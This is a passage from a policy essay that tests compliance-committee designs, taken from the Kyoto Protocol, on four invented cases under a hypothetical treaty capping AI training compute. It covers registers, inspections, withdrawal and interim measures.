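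Writers on AI who discuss environmental treaties usually do so for reasons other than noncompliance. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) argue for a framework convention, the form governments chose for the 1992 climate treaty. Their convention would have a wide scope and would include specific obligations, with mechanisms for carrying them out, on matters where governments already agree. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) praises the Montreal Protocol for providing money and technology that made cooperation attractive to developing countries. This argument concerns getting countries to join and doesn't address what to do when a member fails to comply.

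A report by the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, comes closest to combining help with enforcement. It recommends a UN platform that would have some power to oversee countries and would also help them build expertise. This platform would be closer to a single committee than to Kyoto's two branches. The report draws its lesson on compliance from the IAEA's mix of inspections and technical assistance, and mentions Kyoto only as part of the framework for climate policy.

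The preference for nuclear models is understandable, because many of these proposals are concerned with a government or company secretly building a dangerous system, and nuclear inspectors have long experience of looking for hidden programmes. But an AI treaty would also involve paperwork, and Kyoto's cases were mostly about staff, contracts and late reports. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, every member with a large chip cluster would have four months to compile a register and would then have to update it every quarter. Some governments would probably fail for the same reasons as Greece and Ukraine, and the proposals give little guidance on how to treat those that do.

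## A two-branch committee applied to four AI treaty cases

No AI treaty has produced a compliance case yet, so this section tests Kyoto's design on four hypothetical cases. The treaty, the states and their figures are all invented.

### The invented treaty and its four problem states

The treaty has three main rules. Nobody may use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. Each member has to register its large data centres within 120 days and admit inspectors to a site within 24 hours of a request. The cap is the level above which EU law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The two time limits match those in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors report possible breaches to a compliance committee, which can stop a member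 from buying AI chips from the others.

- The understaffed state has about 40 large data centres and three officials to register them. On the 120th day its register lists 26.
- The state that disputes the count has a company that used 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁴ to generate artificial text for the training. The state reports only the first figure. Inspectors add the two and get 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the cap.
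- The unaware state has a company that announced a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations and then used 2 × 10²⁵. The government learned of this from the inspectors.
- The departing state turns inspectors away from a data centre and gives notice of withdrawal the next day.

### Four ways to handle a case

Under Kyoto's rule, a bureau would send each case to the branch responsible for the obligation at issue. An AI treaty would probably give the cap, the register and inspections to the enforcement branch, because the other members' safety depends on all three. All four states' cases would then go to that branch, leaving the facilitative branch with softer subjects such as reports on national AI policy.

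If the treaty assigned cases by cause, a screening panel would have to find out why each state had failed to comply. The panel would send states that could not comply to the facilitative branch for advice, and states that chose not to comply to the enforcement branch.

A single committee would take every case and choose from a range of measures. The EU's AI Office already works this way, though it supervises companies rather than states. The European Commission (2025) calls the office's approach "collaborative, staged, and proportionate". The office encourages informal cooperation while a company is training its model. It can also demand information, test models, require a company to reduce a risk or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to fine dates only from August 2026, so there is little experience of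 how well cooperation and enforcement work together.

The last design starts every case with advice and sets a deadline, here 30 days. If the problem remains after that, the case automatically passes to the enforcement branch.

| Design | Who decides the route | Time to a binding decision | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| By obligation | A bureau, from the text of the treaty | About 15 weeks, on Kyoto's expedited timetable | Penalising a state that needed help |
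| By cause | A panel, after an inquiry | Perhaps 4 weeks for the inquiry, then 15 | Misjudging the state's motives |
| One committee | Nobody; the committee chooses the measure | Days, if its members agree | Treating powerful states more gently |
| Advice first | Nobody; the deadline decides | 30 days, then 15 weeks | Giving time to a state that is stalling |

### The understaffed state

Kyoto's rule would lead to a declaration of noncompliance, a plan and a suspension of chip purchases. The suspension makes some sense even though the state is not at fault, because a government that can't count its chips should not acquire more. But it would not help find the 14 missing data centres.

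A rule that sorted cases by cause would send the state to advisers if the panel believed its explanation. But an incomplete register looks the same whether officials missed some sites or the government hid them, and outsiders can't easily check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, have no known owner. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A site with 5,000 of these chips, running at half their rated speed, could reach the cap in about 47 days.

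A single committee could send staff to help with the count and restrict chip purchases in the same decision. Its members might also keep granting extensions to a government they sympathize with. A deadline on the advice guards against that, but 30 days is enough only if the problem is a shortage of staff.

The problem may instead be a lack of legal power. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), eleven of the jurisdictions surveyed have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Those bodies test models rather than compile registers, but officials responsible for a register could also lack the power to make a company let them in. Parliament would then have to pass a law, which takes months. Monaco closed its Kyoto case only after adopting a new legal provision on data collection.

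### The state that disputes the count

The inspectors have a good precedent for including the artificial text. EU developers have to count the computing power they use for initial training, later fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The state could reply that developers discard much of this text before training, so counting all of it exaggerates what went into the model. Both positions are reasonable if the treaty doesn't settle the point.

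States could also argue about how to count computing power. If a company trains a small model on the output of a large one, the EU counts the large model's computing power too. Chips can also do arithmetic faster at lower precision, so a state could try to count two 8-bit operations as one standard 16-bit operation and halve its total. Scher and colleagues' draft would prevent this by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

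Even an agreed definition might not decide this case. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* reports that the EU accepts estimates with a margin of error of up to 30 percent. If the inspectors' estimate has the same margin, the true figure could be anywhere from 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.43 × 10²⁵ operations, and the cap is well inside that range.

Under Kyoto's rule, the committee would find this state noncompliant and suspend it over a disagreement about what the rules meant, as happened with Croatia. Under a rule that assigned cases by the cause of noncompliance, neither branch would suit this state, because it is neither unable to comply nor openly refusing. Advisers could give an opinion, but the state could reject it and wait out the 30 days.

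A single committee would do better if it could rule on the definition without first finding a breach. Because the ruling would apply to every member, the committee should also hear experts other than the inspectors whose count is in dispute. Until the committee rules, the company could keep the model in secure storage and not release it. That would protect other members if the inspectors were right, and only delay the release if they were wrong.

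### The unaware state

Kyoto's rule would hold the government responsible whatever it knew. This seems harsh, but if ignorance were a defence, governments would have a reason not to look for violations.

A panel that sorted cases by cause would have to decide whether this government could not control the company or chose not to. The answer may differ from one part of the state to another. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum post about how AI treaties might fail in China, notes that Chinese regulators can lack "the independence, power or incentives" to enforce even national law. Regulators who lack power seem unable to act, but a lack of incentives seems more like a choice by the government above them.

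The same question would come up in a country that relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A government with only voluntary standards might honestly not know that a company had exceeded a treaty cap, but that would be because it had chosen not to make reporting compulsory.

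Scher and colleagues' draft includes a rule that avoids part of this problem. A government that discovers a training run over the limit must report and stop it, and the run can resume only with the international agency's approval. The committee could then judge what the government did after it found out, which is much easier to establish than what it knew before. A government could still delay the discovery by not looking, so the rule would need an accompanying duty to audit the largest developers.

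Giving advice first is the weakest design for this case. Liechtenstein could correct its failure two years late by retiring its emission units, but nobody can undo a training run. The company could also copy or use the model during the 30 days. A single committee could act directly on the data centre and the model while it worked out what the government should have done, but it would need authority over private sites or a government willing to act on its behalf.

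### The departing state

This state has made a choice, although its reasons may be better than they look. It may be protecting military secrets that have nothing to do with AI training, or it may fear a country outside the treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an outsider that acquires enough chips to match the members and starts building data centres to house those chips. The fastest anyone has built a data centre for advanced AI is about four months, and the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. Finke therefore recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal, which would let members leave in time to stay ahead.

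A four-month notice period is shorter than about 70 percent of those in a sample of 86 international agreements. It would also leave little time to judge a violator. Kyoto's expedited procedure took about 15 weeks, so the committee would reach its decision about two weeks before the state left, and any extension would push the decision past that date. If 30 days of advice came first, the state would leave before the committee ruled. The 12 months in Scher and colleagues' draft would avoid this, but would also delay a member with a genuine reason to leave.

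A rule that sorts cases by cause would at least work quickly here, since a refusal to admit inspectors is easy to classify. A single committee might respond to a small state within days. If the United States or China were leaving the treaty, the committee would more likely negotiate, and that might be the right decision.

The other members might also dispute whether the state was entitled to leave. Finke gives the example of North Korea. The United Nations does not recognise its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A compliance committee could spend its few weeks on that question and never consider the refused inspection.

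### The case for two branches

The best argument for a separate advisory branch is that governments might be more honest with it. The understaffed state needs to admit that it doesn't know where 14 of its data centres are. It is risky to admit this to a body that can cut off its chip supply, and rival governments also learn where the state is weak.

Kyoto offers little evidence that the separation works, since no government ever reported itself. Its branches were also not fully separate. The UNFCCC rules listed "the other branch" among the sources of information each branch had to use, so anything a country told the facilitative branch could have reached the enforcement branch, which imposed penalties.

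In such conversations, an AI treaty could reasonably keep a government's explanations and admissions of weakness confidential, but not the location of chips. If advisers learn of an unregistered site with 20,000 chips, the inspectors need to know at once. Experience under the Montreal Protocol suggests that candour depends at least as much on what a government gets in return as on confidentiality. Countries reported themselves to a single committee that could recommend penalties, in some cases because they needed its support to get money.

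Due process is a stronger reason to separate facilitation from enforcement. Someone who helped a government design its register should not later judge whether the register was adequate. The EU's AI Office may face this problem if it cooperates informally with a company during training and then fines it over the same model. The company will argue that the office knew what the company was doing. A penalty also requires notice, evidence and a chance to reply, and an adviser can work much faster without them.

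However, this argument supports having different people and procedures, which a single committee could have. It could employ advisers as permanent staff and appoint a separate panel to decide penalties.

A separate branch might also help protect advice from politics, but it matters more that any government can ask for help and receive it without a vote, because that leaves much less to fight over. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries that competed with Russia helped write the restrictions on its exports, and governments in an AI treaty would have similar temptations. Kyoto's facilitative branch was separate, yet in 2006 it tied over whether to take up its first case.

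### The case against two branches

The main objection is that someone has to choose a branch at the start, when little is known. Researchers also disagree about how much inspectors could establish later. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that allow verification and independent audits. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious, describing methods at different stages of maturity and calling for more research and testing.

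Even good measurements would show only whether a training run exceeded the cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that inspectors would look for large training runs because nobody understands the dangers of AI well enough to check for them directly. Exceeding the cap doesn't show that the model is dangerous, and it shows even less about what the government intended.

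Kyoto avoided the problem by assigning cases according to the obligation involved, but this sent states that needed help to the same branch as states that might need a penalty. An AI treaty would also have to choose between sorting states by the cause of their noncompliance, on poor evidence, and sorting them by obligation, which could put cases with different causes before the same branch.

If it sorted them by obligation, the advisory branch would probably be idle again. The invented treaty contains only the cap, the register and inspections, and none is minor enough to leave to advisers alone. Governments could broaden the branch's work by permanently allowing it to give early warnings about registers, which Kyoto's branch could do only until 2008. That would help the understaffed state, but not the other three.

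States would also ask for the gentler facilitative branch, as Romania, Lithuania and Ukraine all did when they faced penalties. Under an AI treaty, the delay would give a cheating state time to keep training models. During 12 weeks of correspondence, a site with 10,000 H100 chips running at half speed could complete three training runs at the cap and more than half of a fourth. The committee would struggle to tell from the letters whether a government was honest.

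The arguments for splitting the committee justify separate people, separate procedures and some confidentiality, but they don't justify making a state's treatment depend on which branch first receives its case.

### How AI differs from climate

The most important difference between the climate and AI cases is speed. Greenhouse gases do their damage over decades, so it mattered little to the climate whether the enforcement branch took 15 weeks or 37. An H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion standard operations a second. Even with its chips running at half that speed, a data centre could use up the entire hypothetical cap long before a Kyoto-style procedure ended.

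| H100 chips, or the equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 47 days |
| 10,000 | 23 days |
| 100,000 | 56 hours |
| 1,000,000 | Under 6 hours |

A model trained above the cap may turn out to be harmless, but a company could release a dangerous one within weeks of training it. Even a short delay could also change the balance between countries. Finke puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months, and a 15-week case would last about half that long.

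The small number of powerful states is a problem for any committee. Dozens of countries had Kyoto targets, and suspending one hardly affected the rest. In an AI treaty, the most important cases would involve one of two or three governments whose cooperation the treaty needs. Finke expects that unless governments can shut down one another's data centres, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto suggests that reputation is not enough when compliance is expensive, and rearranging the committee's branches would not change that.

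Secrecy would make it harder to hold a fair hearing. Kyoto's hearings were normally public, and a country could see and answer all the information the branch used. In an AI case, the first evidence might come from a spy satellite or an informant inside a company, and the government that supplied it would not want to reveal its source. One solution is to let secret intelligence justify an inspection but not a penalty. The committee would then rely on what the inspectors found, which the accused state could see and dispute. This would fail if the state refused the inspection, so refusal would itself have to count as a breach.

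Private companies also matter much more than they did under Kyoto, where cases were mostly about failures by government offices. A few firms own the most advanced AI, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats this concentration as an advantage because there are few places to check. But a penalty on the state may miss the people who made the decision. A ban on chip purchases would hurt every company in the unaware state, including those that obeyed the rules. Closing one data centre would be more precise, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to all the chips in a building from a single point.

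Finally, a committee needs a benefit to suspend, as Kyoto's had with emissions trading. Access to AI chips could serve the same purpose because so few companies control the supply. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three firms make the fast memory the chips need. Governments that host these companies could stop deliveries to a violator.

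But chips a country already has would keep running. A suspension would also hurt the understaffed state, which must import its chips, far more than a state that makes or designs them. It would therefore work best on the states that pose the least danger. Kyoto had a similar weakness, since losing the right to trade mattered most to governments that wanted to stay in the system.

### Features worth keeping

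The proposals that follow are inferences from the invented cases and from Kyoto's record, and no treaty has tried them together.

The most useful measures would be interim ones that don't depend on the cause. Within 48 hours of credible evidence, the inspectors could stop a training run, put the finished model in secure storage, preserve the computer records and halt chip deliveries to the site, without deciding who was to blame. The measures would lapse after 30 days unless the committee renewed them. Scher and colleagues' draft has two similar powers. Its technical agency can pause a training run that shows worrying signs, and its director can make urgent 30-day changes to the limits without the governing council's approval.

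Some of these orders would be expensive mistakes. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100 chips, 10,000 chips cost roughly $310 million. If they last four years, leaving them idle for a month wastes about $6.5 million, and the delay might cost the company more. The treaty could offer compensation when the evidence proved wrong, which would also discourage careless accusations.

With the immediate danger under control, advisers with their own budget would start helping the state in the first week, while a separate panel decided whether there had been a breach. The interim measures would stay in place, so a state would gain nothing by asking for advice in order to delay. The panel would consider the cause of the breach only when choosing a penalty, after the state had been required to explain itself and inspectors had visited.

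Before a training run begins, members and companies should also be able to get a binding answer about how to count its computing power. No representative should vote on their own government's case, though the most powerful states may refuse to join on those terms.

| State | First 48 hours | Help | What the panel decides later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understaffed | No new chips for unregistered sites | Staff to find and list the missing sites | Whether the gaps were honest |
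| Disputes the count | Model goes into secure storage | Advice on measurement | What the definition covers, for all members |
| Unaware | Run stops, model goes into secure storage | Help with drafting an audit law | How quickly the government acted once it knew |
| Departing | Other members stop chip deliveries | Talks about the reason for leaving | Whether the refusal was a breach |

This approach is limited in the case of the departing state, because inspectors can't seal a data centre they are not allowed to enter. Other members could only take interim measures from outside. The notice period would have to be longer than the longest case to give the panel time to rule. With a 30-day limit on interim measures and a panel that decided within eight weeks, even Finke's four months would be enough.
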